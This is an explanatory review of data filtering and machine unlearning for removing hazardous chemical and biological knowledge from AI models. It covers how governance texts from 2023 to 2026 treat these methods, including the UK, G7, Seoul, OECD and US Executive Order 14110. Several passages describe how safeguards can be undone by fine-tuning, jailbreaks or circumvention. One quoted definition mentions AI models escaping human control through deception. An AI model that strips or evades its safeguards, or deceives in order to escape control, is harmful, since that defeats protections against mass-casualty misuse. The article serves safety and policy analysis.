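# Data filtering and unlearning in AI policy and governance documents, 2023–2026

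## What are data filtering and unlearning, and when does a document expect them?

Data filtering and machine unlearning are two ways to keep an AI model from having dangerous knowledge. Data filtering excludes chosen material from the training data before a model learns from it; many policy documents call this data curation. Machine unlearning further trains or edits a finished model to suppress knowledge or abilities it already has. Here, "removal" refers to both methods. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in place and try to stop people from accessing it.

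Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, mostly with biological or chemical weapons. Policy documents usually class it as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Since 2023, governments, international bodies and AI companies have written about removing it in reports, orders, codes and corporate policies. Some of these texts do little more than mention filtering, while others come closer to instructing developers to do it. To distinguish them, a reader needs some knowledge of how developers make a model and must read the wording closely.

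### From training data to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and the model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. In post-training, they prepare the model for use with shorter rounds of training, including fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples. They then add a chat interface and other software and release the result. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

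Filtering acts on the data before pretraining, while unlearning and refusal training change the model's weights afterward. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, although the model still has the knowledge to answer them. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks harmful, without changing the weights.

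| Measure | Where it acts | What the model still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data, before pretraining | Whatever the filter missed, and whatever the model can infer from the rest |
| Machine unlearning | Weights, after pretraining | Often enough of the knowledge for further training to revive it |
| Refusal training | Weights, after pretraining | The knowledge, plus a trained tendency to decline |
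| Input and output classifiers | Software around the model | The knowledge, untouched |

### How a filter works

A filter scores documents and uses a cut-off to decide which to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A classifier, itself a small language model, scored every document in the training data for harmfulness. The researchers removed everything above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more ordinary science, and in their experiments the harm from over-filtering was mainly in chemistry and biology. No threshold can remove all the hazardous material and keep everything useful, because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same page can help a vaccine researcher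 or an attacker.

A filter's design depends as much on how much computation it needs as on its accuracy, because a training set can run to hundreds of millions of documents. The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tried needed too much computation to run over all of theirs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a two-step filter to address this problem. The researchers had a language model draw up a blocklist of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with fewer than two of those terms passed without further checks, which left less than a tenth of the pretraining data to examine. The remainder could go to a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation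 used to train the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about one in twelve.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that poor filtering may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it may mean training again from scratch.

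### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. Further training then worsens the model's performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. The crudest method runs training backwards on the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts that text less accurately.

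Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied the idea to hazardous knowledge early on, and their method shows the mechanics. Training works by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Theirs has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss and the retain loss both depend on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads. The researchers gave the original model one prompt that called it a novice at a topic, such as bioterrorism, and another that called it an expert. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction from expert to novice. The forget loss shrinks as the activations of the model being trained on hazardous text approach the original model's activations shifted in that direction. The retain loss shrinks as its activations on harmless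 text approach those of the original model. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers and the retain set of general encyclopedia text.

Nobody can list everything a model should keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because the model may also lose whatever the developer fails to protect. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when unlearning removed introductory virology along with more sensitive material. Unlearning can also remove too little. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a forgotten capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept.

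People also use "unlearning" for quite different things, which is a problem for anyone drafting or reading a policy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the research to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A model has no equivalent of a database row that a company could delete, so the reliable way to remove the effect of particular training data is to train a new model without it, which amounts to filtering after the fact. That is expensive, so most methods for today's generative models only make certain outputs less likely. Some people also count output filters as unlearning, though these leave the model unchanged.

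Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for taking out the effect of training data and call the rest "suppression". By their standard, most unlearning of hazardous knowledge is suppression, so a looser use of "removal" doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone. Because "unlearning" can mean either, a clause that calls for it without further detail leaves developers a lot of room. One could retrain a model at great expense, another could install a filter, and both could claim to have complied.

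### Why the difference matters once weights are public

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can run every request through classifiers, and can patch or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The main worry is then jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Data filtering and unlearning add a second defence, because a jailbreak can't extract information the model doesn't contain. But a policymaker might reasonably accept good refusals and classifiers instead.

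Once a developer publishes the weights, however, users can run the model at home without the classifiers and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of the *Deep Ignorance* study, gives the reason: "The unsafe knowledge remains in the model's weights". The blog version of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* therefore treats suppression as plausible only where users reach a model through channels that its developer monitors. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

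If a model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which means collecting suitable material, paying for the computation and knowing how to do the training. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo it by modifying the model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) states that unlearning after pretraining "can be rapidly undone", whereas filtering offers greater resistance. For an open-weight model, the choice between filtering and unlearning may therefore matter more than the choice between unlearning and refusal training. A document that treats filtering and unlearning as interchangeable obscures this difference.

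Filtering also has limits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a capability never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", but a user can still teach the model that capability or supply the missing information at run time through a search tool, a gap that the framework acknowledges. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make such fine-tuning burdensome. According to a mathematical analysis in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), excluding the data is not by itself proof that a model will resist retraining.

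Developers have to filter data before pretraining, so a rule that takes effect when a finished model fails a safety test comes too late for filtering, unless the developer is willing to retrain the model. The developer can still use unlearning, refusal training and classifiers at that point. A government that wants filtering has to ask for it before training begins, when nobody has yet measured what the model can do.

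Filtering and unlearning also remove knowledge that some legitimate users need. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an unlearned model and reserving the full one for approved users such as virologists. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a newer technique with the same purpose, in which developers confine the dual-use knowledge to a small group of parameters during training and cut those parameters out of the public version. Developers can also teach filtered material back to a model, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. All of these options depend on someone deciding who gets which version, whereas everyone who downloads an open release gets the same weights.

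### Two scales for reading a document

Whether a document expects removal depends on two things that are easy to run together. One is the strength of its wording, which is how the text treats the measure. There are five levels:

- Silent: the text does not mention filtering or unlearning.
- Described: the text explains that the measure exists, or how well it works.
- Given as an example: the measure appears as one possible way of meeting some broader aim.
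- Recommended: the text advises developers to use it.
- Required: the text leaves them no choice, at least on paper.

The other is the document's force, meaning what it can compel. An informational document compels nothing and may not even offer advice; the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, makes no policy recommendations. A voluntary document applies to those who sign it or write it for themselves. A document tied to a legal duty gives developers a way to show that they comply with a law, but is not itself law. A binding document is law or has the same effect.

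Three invented sentences show how the scales work. The company policy in the table is a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies in response.

| Invented sentence | Where it stands | Strength of wording | Force of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We require our teams to filter CBRN material from all pretraining data." | A company's frontier safety framework | Required | Voluntary |
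| "Providers must reduce serious risks, for example by filtering training data." | A code that developers use to show compliance with a statute | Given as an example | Tied to a legal duty |
| "Filtering can keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen." | A scientific report for governments | Described | Informational |

The company policy is very clear about filtering, but the company wrote it and can change it. If its teams skip the filtering, critics may complain and customers may leave, but no regulator can order the company to start again unless some other law holds businesses to their published promises.

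The law backs the code's duty to reduce serious risks, and a regulator can demand to know how a developer has met it. The code gives filtering only as an example, so a developer that relies on refusal training and classifiers may comply in full without filtering its data. The example is still evidence that the drafters thought filtering suitable. A developer about to publish its weights with only refusal training in place could expect difficult questions from the regulator.

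The company policy therefore shouldn't be ranked above the code just because its verb is stronger. The policy is exact about the measure but weak on consequences, while the code is less exact about the measure and stronger on consequences. The sentence in the scientific report creates no expectation, however favourable it is to filtering, although drafters of a later code might cite it as their reason for including one. The law would expect removal only if a sentence were at the top of both scales, with "required" in a binding text.

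A sentence that requires "data curation" counts as an expectation of removal only if the surrounding text ties the curation to hazardous knowledge. Developers also curate data to remove duplicates, protect privacy and avoid copyright problems.

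## Which international documents first named training-data controls?

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) seems to be the earliest international text to tie training-data controls to dangerous capabilities. The government published it on 27 October 2023, five days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as a guide for people judging the safety policies of leading AI companies. It sets out nine processes that a good policy might include, and the ninth is "Data Input Controls and Audits". Although it is one government's paper, officials wrote it for an international summit. The G7 and two summits produced four texts of their own within the next seven months, and none took up the idea.

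Six of the nine processes restated promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023. The government added data controls and monitoring for misuse because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than those promises. The companies had some warning. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* contains answers from a letter dated 5 October 2023, and the last of its nine headings is data input controls. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also published policies for the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

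### What the UK government wanted developers to find and remove

The ninth process begins before data collection. Developers should check the law on personal data and copyright, and consider collecting less, since a smaller collection is less likely to include harmful material. They should then audit the data before training. The UK government wanted this audit to cover both the pretraining data and the smaller fine-tuning datasets, which have an outsized influence on how a model behaves. The audit would also cover data that customers use to fine-tune a company's model for themselves. Classifiers and filters would do most of the scanning, and people would check the results.

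The audit has five targets. The first is material that might enhance dangerous capabilities, "such as information about weapons manufacturing or terrorism", which is hazardous knowledge, although the government didn't call it that. The government also suggested consulting biosecurity experts, because other people may not recognise a document as useful for making a biological weapon. The other four targets are familiar from other debates about training data. They are private information, bias, misinformation, and abusive content such as child sexual abuse material.

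Developers are advised to "remove potentially harmful or undesirable input data, where appropriate" from the material they find. The government set no threshold and listed no topics, leaving each developer to judge what is appropriate. A developer could decide that its virology papers are too valuable to lose and keep them all without departing from the advice.

The paper's plan for when to audit training data is better thought out than its wording. The UK government noted that an audit is especially useful before training, because "direct evidence of system behaviour will not be available". Elsewhere in the paper, it suggested that developers describe their planned training data to the authorities before a training run. It also saw a use for audits after training, when a developer whose tests reveal a dangerous capability can check how much the data contributed to it.

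The government warned that "data curation may prove insufficient to prevent dangerous system behaviour", since models generalise well and may work out or discover information that a developer has excluded. Barez and colleagues later raised a similar concern about unlearning. The government therefore treated curation as an extra layer of defence alongside fine-tuning and content filters. It also cautioned that an effective audit leaves the developer with an organised collection of dangerous documents, which it must then store securely.

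The paper does not mention unlearning. Its closest statement is that, for some risks, developers should "explore options to use harmful data to reduce AI systems' dangerous capabilities". Read literally, this describes unlearning fairly well, but the example that follows is fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests, which is refusal training. The government seems to have treated the two as the same. It had little reason to distinguish them in October 2023, since Li and colleagues published their work on unlearning hazardous knowledge only the following year.

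More surprisingly, the government's pages on data controls don't mention open release. The government warned in its pages on scaling up models that nobody can recall an open-source model and that users may strip out its safeguards. It also conceded in its pages on misuse that many of the methods it described are unavailable to developers who release their weights. Filtering training data is one of the few protections that remain in place when a developer releases the weights, so open release was the obvious case in which to recommend it most strongly.

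### The G7 used similar words for a different purpose

Within days, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes the UK, released the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The last of the code's eleven actions is to "implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property".

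The G7's "data input measures" are a different commitment from the British "data input controls", despite the similar name. The G7 encourages organisations to manage the quality of their training data "to mitigate against harmful biases". It suggests transparency, training techniques that preserve privacy, and testing or fine-tuning so that systems don't reveal confidential data. It also asks for safeguards for privacy and copyright. This action doesn't mention weapons, dangerous capabilities or misuse.

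In the first action of its code, on identifying and reducing risks, the G7 asks developers to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including the ways AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". It asks them to test for risks and then apply "appropriate mitigation". The action mentions data only once, when the G7 asks developers to support this testing by keeping records that make their datasets traceable.

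The G7 code does not mention removing hazardous material from training data. It has an action on training data and a separate passage on weapons, but it doesn't connect them. The term "appropriate mitigation" is broad enough to include filtering, as it would any effective measure, so a developer that filtered out hazardous biology would be acting in the spirit of the first action.

### Bletchley and Seoul described the danger more closely than the remedy

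The summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, including China and the United States. The signatories said they were "especially concerned" about risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers of the most powerful systems a strong responsibility for safety, to be met "through systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures". The declaration mentions no training-data measures. This omission is weak evidence of the signatories' views, because the text is too short to cover many technical measures and also leaves out refusal training and classifiers.

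Length is less of an excuse for the document from the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs with considerable procedural detail. Each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explaining how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

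The third paragraph gives "modifying system behaviours" and security controls for unreleased weights as two examples of mitigations. Refusal training fits the first example exactly. Unlearning might fit loosely, since it also changes a trained model. Data filtering hardly fits, because it happens before there is a system to modify. The second example doesn't help once a company has chosen to publish its weights.

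The companies also affirmed eight current best practices, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. The list includes, in some form, all six processes that the UK government's paper of seven months earlier had taken from the July 2023 promises. It omits the two that the paper had added, data controls and misuse monitoring, although the same government announced the new text. Perhaps the companies would only reaffirm what they had already promised, but that is a guess.

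The commitments allow a company to include data filtering in its framework. Companies agree to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and they choose their own mitigations.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes the hazard much more exactly than the Bletchley text. Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This defines the risk by the model's capabilities, which removal also tries to change. However, the ministers offered only "effective data management and protection" on data, in a list of general principles that included privacy and accountability. That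 phrase doesn't meet the test for curation because it isn't tied to hazardous knowledge.

### How the OECD turned the G7 code into questions

According to the think tank Brookings, G7 governments committed in March 2024 to developing ways to monitor who follows the voluntary code. They sought help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* says businesses, academics and civil society groups contributed to a draft monitoring framework before the OECD tested it. The final version opened in February 2025.

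The method was simple. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* groups the eleven actions under seven headings and converts them into questions, which companies answer in their own words for publication. Four of the questions in this first version bear directly on training data:

- how the organisation promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias, "including in training and data collection processes";
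- how it protects intellectual property;
- how it protects privacy and stops systems from revealing confidential data;
- whether it provides information about the sources of its training data.

The first three questions follow the G7's eleventh action almost phrase by phrase, so the questionnaire has the same gap as the code. No question covers whether a company looks for hazardous knowledge in its data. A company could volunteer this information under a general question about the steps it takes to address risks "across the AI lifecycle", but one that does no such filtering can complete the form without saying so.

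In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about data quality and bias by volunteering that it uses classifiers to filter out data that could contribute to "harmful content or information hazards". An information hazard is usually understood as true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as instructions for making a pathogen. But OpenAI's examples are child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence. The report discusses chemical and biological attacks elsewhere, in connection with capability testing and safeguards before release. The answer on data therefore leaves open whether the company filters weapons-related science.

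OpenAI was clearer about how much it relies on filtering. It said that most of the safety work that succeeds happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't address harms that depend on context. It called filtering "an additional layer of defense", nearly the same words the UK government had used in 2023. The argument about context is convincing for hate speech, since the same sentence may be abuse or a quotation in a history book. It is less convincing for a detailed weapons protocol, which is dangerous in most contexts, though much dual-use biology falls between these cases.

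Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost nothing about training-data controls. For each question about training data, Anthropic refers readers to its other publications, mainly the model report on its website. Anthropic researchers published experiments on filtering hazardous material from pretraining data that same year, but someone relying on the OECD's form would not have learned about them.

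The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examines submissions from 20 organisations. Its summary article, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists data filtering among the technical measures they use, along with fine-tuning and output moderation, but does not specify what they filter. They could be filtering several kinds of material, since OpenAI alone reports filtering for pirated material, personal information, explicit images and spam. The article also notes that the reports are sometimes hard to compare, partly because the participants range from builders of frontier models to small teams.

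The OECD has since revised its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 is open to organisations that deploy or provide AI as well as those that develop it, and reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review. At the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to take part, according to the trade publication IT-Online.

### Where the texts fall on the two scales

| Text | What it contains on training data | Strength of wording on removal | Force |
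|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Audit for weapons information, and remove harmful data "where appropriate" | Filtering recommended; silent on unlearning | Informational |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Measures against bias and for privacy and copyright | Silent | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No specific measure | Silent | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No specific measure | Silent | Voluntary |
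| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | A general principle of data management | Silent | Voluntary |
| OECD questionnaire, 2025 | Questions on quality, bias, copyright, privacy and sources | Silent | Voluntary |

The British entry is debatable, but it counts as a soft recommendation because the paper tells developers to remove harmful data "where appropriate". In its opening pages, the UK government calls the paper a "potential menu" and denies that it is suggesting "any particular combination of policies", which could justify ranking filtering as only an example. But those disclaimers apply to every process in the paper and mostly concern what the document can compel, which the other scale already measures. The recommendation has no force, since the government states that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

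The Seoul commitments are stronger than the other voluntary texts because named companies made them publicly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counts four further signatories since the summit and twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. In July 2025, the British minister Feryal Clark was asked how the government would hold signatories to the commitments. She answered, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements". Clark pointed to continuing discussions between developers and the AI Security Institute, and mentioned no penalty. Even a penalty would not have required controls on training data, because a signatory can meet the commitments without ever auditing its data if its other mitigations keep the risk below the threshold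 it set for itself.

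## Did US Executive Order 14110 ask for hazardous knowledge to be removed?

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did not ask for hazardous knowledge to be removed. Sections 1 to 4, which contain its principles, definitions and safety rules, don't tell developers to filter training data or unlearn anything. However, the order's definition of a dangerous model arguably treats a model that never learned hazardous material differently from one that refuses to share it. The order also directed agencies to work on controlling hazardous data before developers could train on it.

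An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers Congress has granted. President Biden used one such power, the Defense Production Act, to require information from AI developers, so part of the order was binding on companies, unlike the G7 and Seoul texts. A later president can cancel an executive order at will, and President Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025.

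### What the clauses asked for

| Clause | Who had to act | Task | Bearing on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(b) | Department of Energy | Build tests for weapons-related outputs and develop "model guardrails" | Names no technique |
| 4.2 | Developers of the largest models | Report training plans, security, test results and safety measures | A developer could report filtering but did not have to do any |
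| 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Recommend ways to oversee models that pose CBRN risks | Left open |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Department of Defense | Commission a study of AI and biosecurity, including government datasets | Concerns data at the source |
| 4.7 | Federal agencies | Review their own data for CBRN risks | Concerns data at the source |

Section 4.1(b) is the closest the order comes to a technical remedy. It gave the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also required the energy secretary to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks". The order does not define "guardrails", but the word usually suggests refusal training or classifiers. It could cover unlearning but hardly data filtering, and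 the same is true of "modifying system behaviours" in the Seoul commitments. The clause did not require companies to use any guardrails the department developed.

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security more freedom by calling for its recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models", which could well include rules about training data. The same clause gives safety evaluations and guardrails as examples of possible rules, but does not mention data.

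Section 4.2, the binding part of the order, required companies developing the most capable models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the model performed in red-teaming. With the test results, companies had to describe "associated measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives". A company could have listed data filtering or refusal training here, whichever it had used, and the clause gave the government no power to object to either.

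Companies had to report planned training as well as training under way, so the government could have learned about a model while its developer still had time to filter the training data. But the only details the clause specified about training were the physical and cybersecurity protections around it, so the reports would not necessarily have described the data.

Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought biological data made a model riskier for its size. But they did not distinguish between kinds of biological data, so a company that left every human virus out of such a model would have had the same duty to report as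 one that included them all.

The order's firmest biosecurity measure required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework. The measure was meant to stop people from acting on dangerous knowledge even if they obtained it. Section 4.6, on open-weight models, uses the word "removal", but to describe users stripping out a model's safeguards. Sections 4.6 and 4.1(a) led to documents from two Commerce Department agencies, NTIA and NIST.

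### A model that refuses and a model that never learned

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which Section 3(k) defines as models that are trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of that data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and are useful in many contexts. Such a model also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse of these abilities.

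Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters on text from the web, and neither model is any good at cyberattacks or deception. Model A's training data contained detailed material on making pathogens, and its developer then trained it to refuse questions about them. Model B's developer filtered that material out before pretraining, so model B answers the same questions badly.

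Model A meets the definition. Its refusals are a technical safeguard, and the definition applies regardless of such safeguards. The model would probably qualify even without that provision, since anyone who can fine-tune it can train the refusals away, which seems to fit "easily modified".

Model B is harder to classify. It doesn't currently perform well at the dangerous task, and the sentence about safeguards doesn't obviously apply, because it concerns measures that stop users from "taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", which model B lacks. Its status therefore depends on how easily someone could teach it the missing material. Model B would meet the definition, as model A does, if a hobbyist could do this over a weekend with papers from a public archive, but not if it took a skilled team several months. The order contains no measure of "easily", whether in money, time or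 skill.

A government lawyer could dispute this interpretation. Leaving out data is a technical measure meant to prevent misuse, so perhaps it counts as a safeguard too. That argument strains the wording, which only makes sense if the model has a capability that users might exploit. A better argument is that connecting model B to a search engine is an easy modification and might supply much of what the filter removed. Only testing could show how much this would raise the model's performance.

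An unlearned model would probably fare worse than model B under this definition, because further training often revives what unlearning suppressed. This reading therefore favours methods whose effects are hardest to reverse. None of the documents from the Bletchley and Seoul summits distinguished between methods in this way, even implicitly.

The advantage for model B would have been small in practice. The interim reporting rule was based on computation, so companies had to report a filtered model above $10^{26}$ operations like any other. No agency or court seems to have decided how "easily modified" applied to a filtered model in the roughly fifteen months the order was in force.

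The drafters' distrust of safeguards looks reasonable in hindsight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had circumvented biosecurity safeguards in its models, including blocks on users from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

### Homeland Security wanted some data out of public databases

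The president had asked the Department of Homeland Security about model training, and the department's CBRN recommendations did address data. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the department finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report and concentrated on chemistry and biology, partly because the Department of Energy was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

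The DHS recommendation closest to filtering was to develop "criteria for tactical exclusion and/or protection of sensitive chemical and biological data". FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* quotes the passage. DHS wanted, for example, to keep sequence information linked to toxicity or the ability to cause disease out of "publicly accessible databases on which AI could train". Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes the recommendation as excluding data from public training materials for large language models.

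Nextgov's paraphrase makes the proposal sound more like data filtering than it was. The department's wording, as quoted by FedScoop, concerns databases and therefore the people who run them. AI developers would not have had to do anything under this recommendation, though a dataset might have become harder for them to obtain. Filtering and database control could leave a model without the same knowledge. But each developer decides what to filter, whereas controlling a database affects every developer, including those who would never have filtered, and every scientist who uses it. The phrase "and/or protection" could also cover less restrictive measures, such as checking who wants the data before releasing it. The department separately encouraged extra credentials for access to high-risk scientific databases.

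In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover asked Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, about open-source models. Callahan replied that they had not been the report's focus and that "the sources of the ingestion of the data" mattered more. Callahan said that some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas, and that "it's the content of the models that I'm more focused on". This is close to the argument for removal, so it is odd that Callahan showed so little interest in open release, where the content of a model matters most.

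The office hoped to work through existing laws and AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House, and Callahan was not asking for new regulation "in the first instance". Callahan did suggest that companies that broke their promises might face civil penalties. Nextgov described the findings as unenforceable, and a spokesperson told it that the office would explore how to act on them through existing coordination groups. On the two scales, the department recommended keeping some data out of public databases, in a document that was only advisory. The passages journalists quoted contain no recommendation that developers filter data they have already collected.

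### The reviews of federal data

Biden could give orders about the government's own databases. Section 4.7 started from the goal of publishing more federal data in machine-readable form, which Congress had made law in 2019, but it told agencies to check first for data that could help someone develop CBRN weapons. It recognized that a dataset could be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others. It also treated AI training as a risk in itself, instructing agencies to consider "the ways in which that data could be used to train AI systems".

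The Chief Data Officer Council, which brings together the officials who manage agencies' data, had 270 days to write initial guidelines for the reviews. Each agency then had 180 days to review everything in its data inventory and deal with the most serious risks. If the council had taken its full 270 days, the agencies' deadline would have been 22 January 2025, two days after Trump rescinded the order.

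*CDO Council 2024 Review* (Dalboe, 2024), published on 30 December, reported that the Chief Data Officer Council had developed "initial AI Security Guidelines" and sent them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Dalboe, the council's chair, did not cite the order, but the guidelines are almost certainly the ones it required. They were still awaiting "further action" three weeks before the order ended. It isn't publicly clear whether any agency carried out its security review, and the timing makes it unlikely that many finished.

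Another difficulty was that guidance on the data inventories came late. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) requires each agency to keep a comprehensive inventory of its data and, with some exceptions, to make public data "open by default". OMB issued it on 15 January 2025, six years after Congress passed the law and five days before the rescission of Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed in February that the guidance remained in effect. The duty to publish data rests on a statute, so it continued after the rescission ended the duty to check data for weapons risks, which rested on the order.

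Rescinding Executive Order 14110 did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. A later order, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, directed officials to identify actions taken under 14110 that conflicted with the new administration's policy and to "suspend, revise, or rescind such actions". Officials had little to rescind in the case of a review that was still unfinished.

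The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum that section 4.8 of Biden's order had called for, also addressed biological data. It directed science agencies to bring researchers and publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and datasets.

### The National Academies argued for more data

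The order's remaining provision on data commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The study was to make recommendations on the risks of training AI on datasets that the government "hosts, generates, funds the creation of, or otherwise owns", especially data on pathogens and data from omics studies, which measure molecules such as DNA and proteins in bulk. The National Academies published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), in March 2025, after the order had been revoked. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced its release.

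The committee doubted that anyone could remove hazardous knowledge from a biological model precisely. "Risky data are hard to define", it wrote, because researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They could not identify in advance which data points to leave out to stop a model from predicting how to make a virus more virulent while keeping it able to predict that a modified virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The committee judged the main alternative, excluding "large swaths of data", impractical because the best models depend on having large amounts of it.

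The biosecurity chapter of the National Academies report describes the option of excluding data on harmful agents from training, but warns that this could weaken models for designing vaccines. Vaccine researchers working on mpox told the National Academies that they were initially barred from the online interface of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Its developers had planned to stop people from using it to design certain viral sequences. The researchers were given access after several weeks. The developers could lift this restriction because it applied to access. If they had instead excluded the relevant viruses from the training data, the model might not have been useful for this work even once the researchers had access.

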